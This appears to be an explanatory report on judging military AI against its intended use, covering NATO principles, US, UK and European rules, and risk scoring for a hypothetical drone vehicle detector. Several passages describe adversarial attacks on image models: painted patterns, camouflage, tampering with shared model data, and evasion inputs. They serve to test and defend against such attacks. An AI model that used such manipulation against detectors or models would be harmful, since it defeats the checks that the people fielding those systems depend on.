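# Assessing bias, adversarial attack and limited interpretability in military AI against its intended use

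## The three risks and the idea of intended use

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to find vehicles in drone footage, sort intelligence reports, rank possible targets and steer uncrewed aircraft. Most of this software uses machine learning, which means engineers train it on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Three weaknesses of such software recur in policy on military AI: it can be biased, an enemy can manipulate it, and its users often cannot find out why it gave a particular answer. Engineers can reduce all three but cannot yet remove them, so whoever approves a system has to judge whether the remaining weaknesses matter for the job it will do. The system's intended use is a written description of that job, including its users, place, conditions and consequences.

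Consider a program that marks military vehicles in overhead images. An intelligence unit wants to use it to sort several years of archive imagery, so that analysts can start with the frames most likely to contain vehicles. If the program misses a quarter of the vehicles and flags a few tractors, the analysts lose some time, and the missed vehicles stay in an archive that nobody had managed to look through. A targeting team wants to use the same program to propose vehicles for attack. In that use, a flagged tractor can lead to a farmer's death, and a missed rocket launcher can go on firing. The targeting team could reasonably refuse the same software that the intelligence unit could reasonably accept.

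Reporting a tank where there is only a tractor is a false positive, and failing to report a tank that is there is a false negative. Published accuracy figures often combine the two. In 2024 Bloomberg published Pentagon data on Maven, a US military platform for intelligence and targeting. According to Air Force Times, the data showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. These figures are two years old and probably out of date. Even when they were new, neither office could have used them to decide whether to use the software, because 60% might mean many missed vehicles, many false detections, or some of both.

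### What a test score covers

Conventional software follows rules that a programmer wrote. A rule-based tank detector might flag any object that is six to ten metres long and warmer than the ground around it. When it fails, an engineer can read the rules, find the one responsible and rewrite it. A trained model instead relies on internal numbers called parameters. People label thousands of images, and a training procedure adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs match the labels. A small detector has a few million parameters and a large one more than a hundred million, and they contain no written rules for an engineer to read.

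Engineers then test the model on labelled images kept out of the training set. Write *x* for an image, *y* for its correct label, and *P* for the distribution (roughly, the overall mix) of images and labels that the test set was drawn from. The test score estimates the probability that the model's answer equals *y* when *x* and *y* come from *P*. Soldiers need to know the same probability under *Q*, the mix that the model will meet in use. If *P* and *Q* match, a large enough test gives a good estimate of it. If they differ, the score alone sets no limit on how badly the model may do in use. *Multiple Distribution Shift* (Ngu, Taparia and colleagues, 2025), a study with co-authors at West Point and the US Department of Defense, describes this match as a basic assumption of machine learning. The team built sets of simulated aerial images in different weather to study what happens when the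 assumption fails.

A difference between *P* and *Q* is called a distribution shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several kinds. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the link between an input and its correct label does not, as when a camera starts to produce blurred pictures or a car designed for American roads is driven in Britain. In a concept shift, the meaning of a label changes, as the meaning of "military vehicle" would if an enemy began to mount rockets on civilian pickups. In a label shift, the proportions of the different kinds of object change, but each kind looks the same as before.

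Label shift can make most of a detector's alerts wrong even when its error rates stay the same. Suppose a detector recognises 90% of tanks and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for tanks. In archive images of an armoured unit's base, half of 1,000 vehicles are tanks, so the detector raises 450 correct alerts and 5 false ones. On a civilian road, only one vehicle in 1,000 is a tank. Out of 100,000 vehicles there, the detector finds 90 of the 100 tanks but also flags 999 cars and lorries, so about eleven in twelve alerts are wrong.

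Other shifts also change the error rates. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) trained 35 versions of image detectors to find landmines lying on the surface, using photographs of realistic replicas on grass and gravel in Italy. They tested each version on further Italian images and then on images from the United States, where the terrain, camera angle and distance differed and the replicas varied in size and colour. All 35 were less accurate on the American images. YOLOv12-Small, which had the best overall score in Italy, found about 85% of the mines there and about 40% in the American images. The share of its alerts that were correct fell from 92% to 46%.

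Another detector, RF-DETR-Large, scored slightly lower in Italy, but its performance dropped much less in the United States. It found 81% of the mines in Italy and 68% in the United States, but it is about eighteen times slower. A mine-clearance team with a lot of footage from familiar ground might sensibly choose the faster detector, but a team about to enter a new country should not. Based on the Italian scores alone, both teams would have chosen the faster one. The experiment covers only one move between two countries, and the paper calls for tests across several.

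An earlier release of the data also had the labels for the two types of mine swapped in the American images. Correcting the swap raised one family of detectors' average score on those images by about 25 percentage points. A poor result may therefore come from bad labels or a bad model, so anyone who assesses a system has to check both.

Defence organisations call this work testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Roughly, verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it suits its intended use. A detector can pass verification but fail validation, as YOLOv12-Small would if its specification mentioned only Italian grass.

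### Bias, attack and limited interpretability

Bias is systematic error that falls more heavily on some people, objects, places or options than on others. A detector that misses few tanks but nearly half of all ambulances is biased, even if its overall score is the same as that of an unbiased detector that misses one vehicle in ten of every type. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) uses a narrower definition that concerns individuals and groups of people, and describes two ways such bias does harm. It can make civilians look like threats. For example, a system whose designers treated prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status would pick out migrant workers, who use them a lot. Bias can also cause a system to overlook civilians. Software that estimates how many civilians are near a target may fail to count people in wheelchairs if its training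 data contained few of them. The first error is a false positive and the second a false negative, and both could occur in one strike.

Bruun and Bo, who work at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, think that eliminating every bias is nearly impossible and would instead limit how the system is used. Their example of a low-risk case is an attack on clearly identifiable military objects in an area without civilians, where the system need not draw conclusions from how people look or behave.

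An adversarial attack is a deliberate manipulation of a system's inputs, training data or model to make it fail. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, ties these attacks to the statistical way such systems work and treats them as a problem on top of the threats that all software faces. Researchers have altered stop signs so that image classifiers took them for speed-limit signs. A military counterpart would be a pattern painted on a tank to make a particular detector fail. Plain camouflage can have a similar effect. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. This is a practitioner's estimate, and such camouflage also hides vehicles from human eyes,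 but the example illustrates that an opponent, unlike bad weather, can adapt to the detector.

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand why a system produced an output; NATO uses the closely related term "explainability". Low interpretability makes a wrong answer harder to notice, though it does not itself cause the error. In a 2021 US Air Force test, engineers took an experimental program trained on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at a slant, and fed it data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost straight above. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25% of the time while its stated confidence was 90%, Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The evidence is one officer's summary, without a sample size, and today's models are far better. The program's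 confidence worried Simpson most. An operator who saw only "missile, 90%" would have had no reason to doubt it. An operator who could see what the program had responded to might have noticed that the viewing angle was new.

How much limited interpretability matters also depends on the job. Luke Cropsey, an Air Force officer who ran its battle-network programmes, argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that in narrow uses operators still have a fairly good idea of what the result should look like, and so can check it. An analyst sorting archive images can check the results by looking at the pictures, but a staff officer whose software has ranked several hundred targets by importance has a much harder time, because a target's importance can't be checked by looking at an image.

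Ordinary faults in software and data are separate from these three risks, though they can look the same from the outside. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US–Iran war, a Tomahawk missile struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. At least 168 people died, according to UN and Iranian officials. US forces were using Maven in the campaign, and more than 120 members of Congress asked whether AI had picked the school. People briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that the coordinates came from old intelligence, which nobody had updated since the school replaced part of a military compound. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* recounts a later Los Angeles Times report of specific technical failures in the military's target records. If those reports are right, a model with none of the three weaknesses could still have passed on the same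 coordinates.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A detector may miss a truck because its training images contained few trucks of that type, because the crew had draped the truck in a net made to defeat the software, or because a faulty data link dropped the frame. More images would help with the first problem. The second requires testing the system against a live opponent or keeping it away from one. An engineer can fix the third by repairing the link.

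### NATO's principles

The defence ministers of NATO, the military alliance of North American and European states, endorsed the alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021. It contains six Principles of Responsible Use, which resemble a set that the US Department of Defense had adopted the year before. David van Weel, then the NATO official in charge of emerging technology, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that principles "need to be verifiable as well". In the strategy's public summary, NATO and its members commit themselves to the following:

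- Lawfulness: they will develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where these apply.
- Responsibility and accountability: they will use appropriate judgment and care, and clear human responsibility will apply.
- Explainability and traceability: applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent", and either NATO or its members will have ways to verify and assess them.
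- Reliability: applications will have "explicit, well-defined use cases", and testing of their safety, security and robustness will take place "within those use cases across their entire life cycle".
- Governability: they will use applications according to their intended functions, and will be able to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.
- Bias mitigation: they will take proactive steps to minimise "any unintended bias" in applications and data sets.

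The reliability principle ties assessment to use most directly. To satisfy it for a vehicle detector, someone must first write down the use case and then test the detector within it, because showing that the detector is robust in general is not enough. The same applies to adversarial attack, since the strategy places protection against interference, manipulation and sabotage under reliability. The word "unintended" also ties the assessment of bias to use. Every detector favours something, and a unit may deliberately set one to report too many vehicles instead of too few, so calling such a skew unintended requires a record of what the designers and users intended. Elsewhere, the strategy uses "bias" to mean bias against personal traits such as gender and ethnicity, so a detector that fails in snow fits better under reliability.

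When NATO's leaders endorsed a revised strategy in July 2024, they kept the six principles, which the alliance had already extended to autonomous systems that use AI. In the revised summary, NATO added the aim of an alliance-wide TEVV system, with facilities that can test applications under varied technological, procedural and operational conditions. Part of this system now exists. A test range for uncrewed systems in Latvia began its first TEVV campaign in March 2026, according to NATO's *Innovation and technology*, which the alliance updated on 30 November 2026 and which still lists all six principles.

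The published texts do not set a maximum rate of false positives, a number of attacks that a system must withstand, or a point at which "appropriately understandable" begins. There may be more detail in private, since Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) noted that NATO had released only a summary of the revised strategy. But there is also a good reason to leave thresholds out, which is that the tolerable level of risk depends on the application. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a level for this reason, and it is also why the two offices could disagree about one detector. A single NATO-wide error limit would be too strict for the archive or too lax for the targeting team. The drawback of having no common limit is that two members can test the same system, find the same weaknesses and reach opposite decisions, both within the principles. The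 wording allows this because it leaves assessment and certification to procedures at "a NATO and/or national level".

NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board is meant to make practice more consistent across the alliance. Defence ministers approved it in October 2022, and it first met in February 2023. Each member country nominates one person, who may come from government, academia, industry or civil society. Under its published mandate, the Board turns the principles into practical tools, including a certification standard, and gives members a forum for comparing methods. Within NATO's own organisation, the people who run AI projects periodically assess their own compliance. Everything the Board produces is voluntary for national armed forces, and it has no stated power to stop a member from fielding a system. Its mandate also includes a warning against raising "unnecessary barriers"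 to adoption.

So the common baseline depends a good deal on members continuing to want the same thing. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian think tank the International Centre for Defence and Security, argues that they no longer do. It says that the United States, in its competition with China, has abandoned many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy and now puts speed of adoption first. European governments had assumed that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would continue to comply with the principles.

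## Writing down the intended use and its limits

NATO's strategy calls for well-defined use cases, but its public summary does not explain how to write one. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive for the ministry's own staff, requires them to define a system's operational design domain, a term from the self-driving car industry for the conditions a system is designed to handle. The definition can include limits of place, time and function. Staff must then set performance targets for those conditions, test the system across all of them and at their edges, and show that it behaves safely when it meets something outside them. The system may still make mistakes under the defined conditions, and there is no evidence that it will work under others.

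A statement of intended use has to cover the operating conditions, who acts on the output, how long they have to check it, and what happens when it is wrong. The operating conditions alone would not distinguish the intelligence unit's intended use of the vehicle detector from the targeting team's, because both might fly the same drone over the same fields in the same weather.

### A worked example

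The requirement "detect vehicles from drones" doesn't specify which vehicles or what conditions. Two testers could both follow it, yet one could pass a detector after trying it on lorries in summer and the other could fail it after trying it on tanks in snow. The table shows a more specific statement that a hypothetical artillery brigade in Latvia might write if it wanted the detector to help its analysts watch live video. It uses invented numbers and lists the test that each line makes possible.

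| Part | What the brigade writes | Test that becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Mark tanks, self-propelled guns and rocket launchers in live video | Count misses separately for each type |
| User | A trained image analyst at brigade headquarters | Run trials with such analysts, not the developer's engineers |
| Decision affected | Whether to send a second drone for a closer look, which must happen before anyone proposes a strike | Compare analysts' decisions with and without the software |
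| Sensor | One model of daylight camera, 300 to 800 metres up | Use footage from that camera at both ends of the range and just beyond |
| Place and season | Farmland and villages in eastern Latvia, May to September, daylight, no fog | Score each terrain, month and type of light separately |
| Targets and bystanders | About one vehicle in 500 is a target; tractors, buses and ambulances use the same roads | Test for bias between types of civilian vehicle, in realistic traffic |
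| Opponent | Uses nets, paint and decoys, but has no access to the software | Run trials against a team with the same means |
| Time for review | At least 30 seconds per alert | Measure how many false alerts analysts catch in 30 seconds |
| Cost of errors | A missed launcher can go on firing; a false alert wastes a flight and, if the second look also fails, can kill civilians. The detector may miss 15% of targets and flag 1% of civilian vehicles, but only 0.1% of ambulances | Pass or fail the detector on each limit |
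| Fallback | Analysts watch the raw video and cover fewer drones | Switch the software off during an exercise |
| Excluded uses | Night, snow, thermal cameras, identifying people, guiding a weapon | Check that the software warns the user or stops |

The brigade can check some of these lines against each other before it runs any test. Suppose 600 vehicles pass under a drone in an hour. A detector that just meets its limits will raise about six false alerts and one correct one. That ratio is tolerable here because a false alert normally leads only to a second look. But reviewing these alerts at 30 seconds each takes three and a half minutes, so an analyst responsible for 17 drones would spend the whole hour on alerts. The statement therefore also needs a limit on the number of drones per analyst, which can't be worked out from the detector's accuracy alone.

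The limits also determine how large the test must be. If a detector makes no errors in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. To show that it flags fewer than one ambulance in 1,000, they need about 3,000 independent views of ambulances with no false alerts. Successive frames of the same ambulance are not independent. A brigade that cannot collect that many views has to loosen the limit or rely more on the second drone.

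The line about traffic guards against label shift. The British directive requires teams to describe the distributions of their training and test data, but also notes that engineers may need to over-represent rare objects so that the model learns to recognise them. Testers should therefore take the proportion of targets from the use statement, not the training images.

If the system is a weapon, the target line needs more care. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended, or else break off or request the operator's input. Scharre (2023), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, pointed out that the previous version had limited only the time.

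Limits on time and area can still leave a gap. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a drone swarm that a brigade sends against a formation of tanks 20 minutes after reconnaissance found it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. A lone tank nearby may be within the permitted time and area, but it may not belong to the formation the commander approved as a target. A use statement could settle this by specifying whether the approval lapses when the formation breaks up, and testers could then stage the situation in an exercise.

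### What official descriptions leave out

The use-case annex to the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) describes nine military uses of AI. A working group wrote the descriptions to illustrate benefits and risks, so it would be unfair to read them as test specifications, but they give an idea of how much an assessor would still have to ask.

One of the fuller descriptions is of a network of radars, cameras and microphones that covers a country's airspace. AI manages the sensors, classifies and tracks aircraft, and instructs weapon stations to stop hostile drones. The group names the users and describes a fallback for when some sensors fail: operators have to piece the picture together by talking to each other, so they should train with and without the network and with different combinations of failures. An exercise could test this. But the network is supposed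 to classify aircraft "within a pre-defined probability range", and the group does not give the range, so a tester could not tell whether a network that classified 95% of aircraft correctly had passed. The group also lists neutral parties among those affected without mentioning airliners, and does not specify how long an operator has to intervene before a weapon station fires.

Another use case is a tanker aircraft whose refuelling boom finds the receiving aircraft by itself. The group names the right variables (light, background and type of receiver) but sets no limits on them. It does not list the receivers, specify how dark it can get, or describe what the boom should do if it loses track of the receiver. An air force could fill these gaps fairly easily, since it knows which aircraft its tankers serve and can measure the light.

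The gaps are much larger for an autonomous armed drone, which an operator sends to disable targets or infrastructure "in the field". The description doesn't specify where the drone will operate, which targets it may attack, how serious a mistaken strike would be or how much time there is for review. If the connection drops, the operator's display should indicate whether the drone is likely to continue, pick a new target, hover or abort. The group leaves the choice between these behaviours to national and EU rules, though each would need a different test. It also suggests that operators could tell the drone never to fire on people in a given area. To test that, someone would first have to decide how reliably the drone must recognise people, including those inside vehicles. Whoever tests the drone also needs to see the real target list, which armed forces would probably keep secret.

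### Narrow and broad statements

The Latvian brigade's statement is narrow and will stop being useful in October. The brigade will then have to put the detector away, pay for new tests or ignore the limit.

Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that a clear scope makes it easier to confirm that a decision-support tool works, and less likely that people will use it in untested ways. Their example of a tightly scoped tool is a program that uses an image to work out which ground a sniper could see from a given point. They think tools that predict human behaviour, such as an uprising or an attack, deserve much more scrutiny.

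Suppose the brigade asks instead for approval in four kinds of terrain, in three seasons and with two kinds of camera. That makes 24 combinations, and testers who wanted 3,000 views of ambulances in each would need 72,000. They could pool the results, but the average can be good even if the detector fails in one combination. Such differences can be large, as with the landmine detectors that did well in Italy and badly on American images.

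A brigade can also start with a narrow statement of intended use and plan to widen it. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 7* (2026), which covers the safety of military equipment, teams may consider later uses while they are still designing a system, so that they know the risks in advance. They also consider whether different applications need separate safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular application in a particular environment. The brigade could get approval for summer use, list snow and thermal cameras as the likely next uses, and run the detector through its first winter without acting on the alerts. This seems better than starting with a broad statement, because the brigade gathers evidence before the wider use is approved. In a war, the brigade may not have time for a winter trial.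 Its commander may then approve the wider use on limited evidence, but the statement should record how limited that evidence was.

### Changes that reopen an assessment

The US directive can require another senior review of an approved autonomous weapon if its algorithms, missions, operating environments or targets change, or if the countermeasures its users expect change. The change must be large enough to put the new version "outside the scope of what was previously approved". This gives developers a reason to prefer broad statements of intended use, since moving a weapon approved for "all terrain" to different terrain would not trigger another review.

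The brigade's detector is not a weapon, so the US directive would not cover it. The British equipment rules apply more widely and include changes to procedures, connected equipment and operators' training. They are also weaker, because updating the risk assessment for a use outside the safety case is good practice but not compulsory. Under the ministry's stricter AI directive, staff must retest a system after retraining it and, when the context of use changes, re-examine how people control the system and who is responsible for it. Just Security reported that in 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update its own directive within 90 days, so the US list may have changed.

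For the brigade, these rules together suggest reopening the assessment after any of the following:

- a new version of the model, or a move to different computer hardware
- a new camera, flying height, region or season
- new target types, or a marked change in civilian traffic
- a new kind of camouflage or decoy
- analysts with less training, less time per alert or more drones to watch
- a new decision that depends on the alerts, or the loss of the second look

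The last two items are easy to miss because the software stays the same. In July, the analysts send a second drone after every alert. By September, the last fifty alerts have all been correct and drones are scarce, so the analysts start to skip this second look. A neighbouring battalion then asks for a copy of the alerts and puts them on the map it uses to choose targets. Nobody has asked for approval, because each step looked like a small convenience, but alerts that were once used to decide where to look are now used as proposed targets. The numbers in the use statement help here because a log can show that analysts skipped the second look or spent nine seconds on an alert, but not that they stopped using the software "appropriately".

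### Models without a particular purpose

Assessing a system against its intended use assumes that someone can specify that use. This is harder for large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can respond to almost any request. Probasco and colleagues describe early demonstrations of an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, suggests courses of action and sends commands to uncrewed vehicles.

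Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that claims of safety for such models have lost their meaning. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not vehicles in general. Similarly, they argue, a model's results on puzzles and other general tasks cannot establish that it is fit for command and control or for finding targets. This applies even to capable models, since a model could solve every puzzle in a benchmark without anyone having tested it on the radio messages that a brigade intercepts. If its intended use is to "support commanders", no test result would clearly count as a failure.

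One reply is that an armed force approves a model for a particular use, and can test it for that use however general the model is. Khlaaf and Myers West accept part of this, since they want assessments to address specific uses and contexts. Armed forces already restrict capable systems in a similar way. Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets on their own, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator decides whether to attack. Lawyers who review a new weapon likewise judge it by its normal or expected use. So an army could approve a language model only for translating intercepted messages from one dialect of Arabic, with a linguist checking every message that mentions a location. Testers could measure its errors on such messages and ignore its other abilities.

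The reply works for the translator if engineers connect it only to the radio receiver and give users no way to ask it for anything else. It works less well when the only restriction is a written rule. Probasco and colleagues worry that a tool that converses in ordinary language encourages operators to treat it like a human companion and use it for untested tasks. Some weaknesses are also in the model itself, whatever its use. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that military systems often share models with commercial products, so someone who tampers with the commercial model's data or parameters could affect the translator too. An assessor therefore needs some evidence about the model as well as the use.

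The reply fails for an all-purpose assistant, because its approved use is as loosely defined as the model's purpose. An army would have to divide the assistant's work into separate tasks and approve only the ones it had tested. Even then, people can cross from one task to another without noticing. The UK Ministry of Defence excludes common office assistants from its AI directive when the material they produce carries little risk, but includes AI that supports operational decisions. A staff officer who uses the office assistant to tidy meeting notes, and then to summarise the intelligence on a proposed target, has moved from the first category to the second in the same program.

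## Choosing the level of scrutiny: NATO, US, UK and European rules

After writing its statement of intended use, the Latvian brigade has to find out how much checking the detector needs and who can approve it. Both depend largely on whether the detector is part of a weapon and whose forces will use it. If the brigade were American and the detector were part of a drone that chose and attacked tanks by itself, three senior Pentagon officials would have to approve the drone before formal development, and three would have to approve it again before any unit could use it.

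### What triggers a review

NATO's own procedures give the brigade little guidance. The alliance's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began developing a certification standard in 2023, and NATO also worked with the Pentagon on a toolkit for responsible AI. A US official said in 2024 that the toolkit was not public, and NATO does not appear to have published it or the standard since. Companies therefore can't design products to meet the standard, and outsiders can't tell whether it contains thresholds. Even a published standard would be voluntary for national forces.

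In the United States, the level of scrutiny depends mainly on how much a weapon does without a person. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons sorts weapons mainly by the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets itself once someone has switched it on. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that a person watches and can stop.

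The US Department of Defense requires a senior review of autonomous weapons, but the directive exempts several kinds of weapon:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at objects such as missiles and drones
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, again only against objects
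- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by jamming them

Suppose an attack drone carries the vehicle detector. If an operator picks one of the tanks the detector has marked and the drone flies to it, the drone is semi-autonomous and exempt from the review. If the drone can also pick a new tank after losing its radio link, it has an autonomous mode and needs the review, even if its crews expect to use that mode rarely.

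An exempt weapon still has to be tested, and the project team has to document why it is exempt, ideally once before development and once before fielding. But whether a weapon is exempt doesn't depend on how carefully the operator checks each target. The drone counts as semi-autonomous whether its operator accepts each of the detector's suggestions after two seconds or compares each one with video from a second drone.

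The directive also covers only weapons, so it excludes the brigade's surveillance detector and software that recommends targets to a headquarters. The House of Representatives' draft of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

The UK Ministry of Defence's AI directive, JSP 936, applies to systems that use AI, whether or not they are weapons. A British brigade would therefore have to follow it for both the surveillance detector and the armed drone.

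The European Union has no comparable trigger. Its AI Act excludes systems that are exclusively for military use, and the European Defence Agency, which helps EU members develop military equipment together, offers them non-binding guidance. The white paper that the agency's working group finished in May 2025 comes with a guideline on assessing risk. Teams would use it because they found it helpful or their government required it.

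### Rating the risk

The US Department of Defense's *Defense AI Guide on Risk* (DAGR), part of its Responsible AI Toolkit, sets out a detailed but voluntary method for rating the risk of AI systems. Its questions are "not intended to serve as go/no-go criteria", and a good result does not authorise anyone to operate a system.

A team using the guide first decides which consequences count as minor, modest, major and extreme. It lists the system's risks under six headings: social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability. It then scores each risk by its probability and consequence. The probability bands are wide. "Very unlikely" covers probabilities up to about 20%, "unlikely" runs from 21% to 50%, "likely" from 51% to 80%, and "very likely" covers anything above 80%.

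In the guide's worked example, a likely event with extreme consequences scores 12. A safeguard then makes the event very unlikely, which lowers the score to 4. This is the residual risk, which someone has to accept or refuse. The scores are consistent with a table that ranks probability and consequence from one to four and multiplies the ranks.

The team adds up the scores under each heading and compares them with limits the decision-maker has chosen. In the guide's example, each risk must score below 6 and each heading below 30, and there must be no risk of harm to people or the environment. Hardly any weapon could meet that last condition, but decision-makers can set others. If the system exceeds the limits, the team should escalate the decision, though the guide doesn't specify to whom.

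The wide bands cause trouble when a rare error has many chances to occur. The Latvian brigade allows its detector to flag one ambulance in 1,000. A team assessing an armed drone whose detector has the same error rate might score the risk that it flags any particular ambulance. That event is very unlikely and its consequences are extreme, so the score is 4. But if 3,000 ambulances come into view over a summer, the probability of at least one false alert is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. A team that scored the risk over the whole summer would call the event very likely and give it 16. With a limit of 6, the drone would pass on the first score but fail on the second.

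The choice matters less for the brigade's surveillance detector. A false alert normally wastes one flight, a minor consequence, so the detector would score 1 or 4 and pass either way. For anything more dangerous, the team should record the period and the number of encounters that each probability refers to. It should also keep the measured error rate next to the score, because a detector that flags 19% of ambulances would fall into the same band as one that flags 0.1%.

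The sums also depend on how finely a team divides its risks. A team that lists "misses tanks in rain" and "misses tanks in fog" separately will probably get a higher total than a team that lists "misses tanks in bad weather". A decision-maker who compares two systems by their totals may therefore favour the one whose team thought less about what could go wrong.

DAGR also has a method for systems that depend on each other. Suppose the brigade's detector has a total of 7 under the operational heading after mitigation, and a neighbouring battalion feeds the detector's alerts into planning software. If the battalion judges the strength of the dependency to be 30%, it adds 2.1 to the planning software's operational total. This at least makes the battalion consider where its data comes from. But the 7 reflects the effect of a false alert on the brigade, which is a wasted flight, whereas a false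 alert on the battalion's targeting map could kill someone. The battalion would do better to score the detector's errors again for its own use than to add 30% of the brigade's score.

The guide's order for dealing with risks is more useful. It tells teams to start with data, then move through infrastructure, security, accountability and resources to the operation of the model. Data comes first because bad data undermines everything later in the list. The swapped mine labels, for example, distorted one set of detectors' test results.

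The British directive also has teams rate a project's risk, and a higher rating requires a more senior approver. The rating therefore matters more in practice than a DAGR score, because a team that underrates its project also avoids senior attention. Someone outside the team needs to check the rating.

Directive 3000.09 has no such scale. An autonomous weapon either needs the senior review or is exempt from it. The European guideline does not score risks either, although its working group says that regulations and guidelines should define tolerable risk based on a system's autonomy and how likely and severe the hazards are.

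### The evidence on attack, interpretability and bias

Directive 3000.09 is most specific about adversarial attack. Testing has to give sufficient confidence that a weapon works "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", and the armed services must design the weapon's AI to withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing (feeding a system false signals). In an exercise, the opposing team would therefore have to learn what the detector catches and change its methods in response, rather than hang the same nets on the same tanks every day.

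The directive also requires technology and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain, in proportion to the possible consequences of an unintended attack or outside interference. Operators need a display that clearly shows the system's status and which actions are theirs. A display could do both without showing why the detector mistook a lorry for a rocket launcher, so the project team has to decide whether the operator is among the "relevant personnel" who need that explanation.

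On bias, the directive mostly repeats an ethical principle the Pentagon adopted in 2020, which commits the department to "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias". The directive's policy section does not specify which groups or objects a team should compare, or how large a difference is too large.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 5 June, added US requirements that are not limited to weapons. It tells military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and requires them to make sure that the AI is reliable and robust. Reliability is the ability to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". This definition suits an assessment against intended use, because someone has to specify both the requirement and the conditions.

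The memorandum's definition of robustness goes further than NATO's reliability principle, which calls for tests of robustness within a system's defined use cases. Under the memorandum, a robust system maintains "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". A detector intended for the Latvian summer should therefore still work to some extent in snow, though the memorandum doesn't specify how well.

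A detector that recognised snow and switched itself off could meet the British requirement for safe behaviour outside a system's defined limits. But it would detect nothing, so it would be hard to call robust in the American sense. For the brigade, switching off is probably better, because the analysts can go back to the raw video, but for a gun that defends a base against incoming missiles, poor performance may be much better than none. A project team working under both sets of rules should therefore write down what the system ought to do outside its limits.

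The memorandum also forbids agencies to develop or use AI to "embed ideological bias", which differs from the unintended bias in NATO's principles. A detector that misses half of all ambulances because its training images contained few of them would not break this ban, but it could fail the reliability requirement if someone had specified how well it must recognise ambulances. A language model could recognise every type of vehicle equally well and still slant its summaries towards a political view. The memorandum does not define ideological bias, so a tester would first have to find out what the agency means by it. As long as the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 stands, the older duty to minimise unintended bias also applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

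### One entry in the European guideline

The European Defence Agency's guideline covers about 20 risks. For nearly all of them, it describes the damage and lists metrics and mitigations. The entry on evasion attacks shows how a team could use the guideline.

The entry describes an attacker who makes small changes to an input, so that it looks normal to a person but the model misclassifies it. The damage is a wrong classification whose cause people have trouble seeing. The metrics are explainability and reliability. There are three groups of mitigations:

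- Monitor the model while it is in use.
- Add manipulated examples with the correct labels to the training data.
- Write a threat model, which describes what the attacker can do, and build in defences, such as a check for unusual activity inside the model.

The brigade has already done part of this work, because its use statement includes a simple threat model in which the opponent has nets, paint and decoys but no access to the software. Engineers could photograph tanks under nets, label them as tanks and add the images to the training data. Once the detector is in use, analysts could record any tanks they find in the video that it missed.

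But the entry describes only some of the attacks that the brigade expects. A net over a tank is a large change that often looks abnormal to a person, and a decoy is an entirely new object. The brigade would have to extend the entry to cover both and add a more direct metric, such as the share of tanks that the detector finds with and without nets. The obvious name for this metric is robustness, but the guideline lists robustness for attacks that extract information about a model, not for evasion. The brigade would still have to decide how large a drop in the share of tanks found it could accept.

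Other entries are less practical. The only mitigation for incomprehensible behaviour is to "force the algorithm to provide more meaningful results", which is closer to an aim than a method. For a biased model, the guideline recommends expert review of the training data and independent tests. It also allows a team to accept the bias and publish the training data for transparency, which would be difficult if the images came from a secret sensor.

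The guideline is more helpful on how the choice of metric depends on use. If a detector misreads one frame of a video, the next frame may correct the mistake, but if it has only one photograph, the mistake becomes the final answer. A team could therefore reasonably tolerate a higher error rate per image in the brigade's live video than in a system that receives one image of each place.

### Who approves, and whether the decision binds

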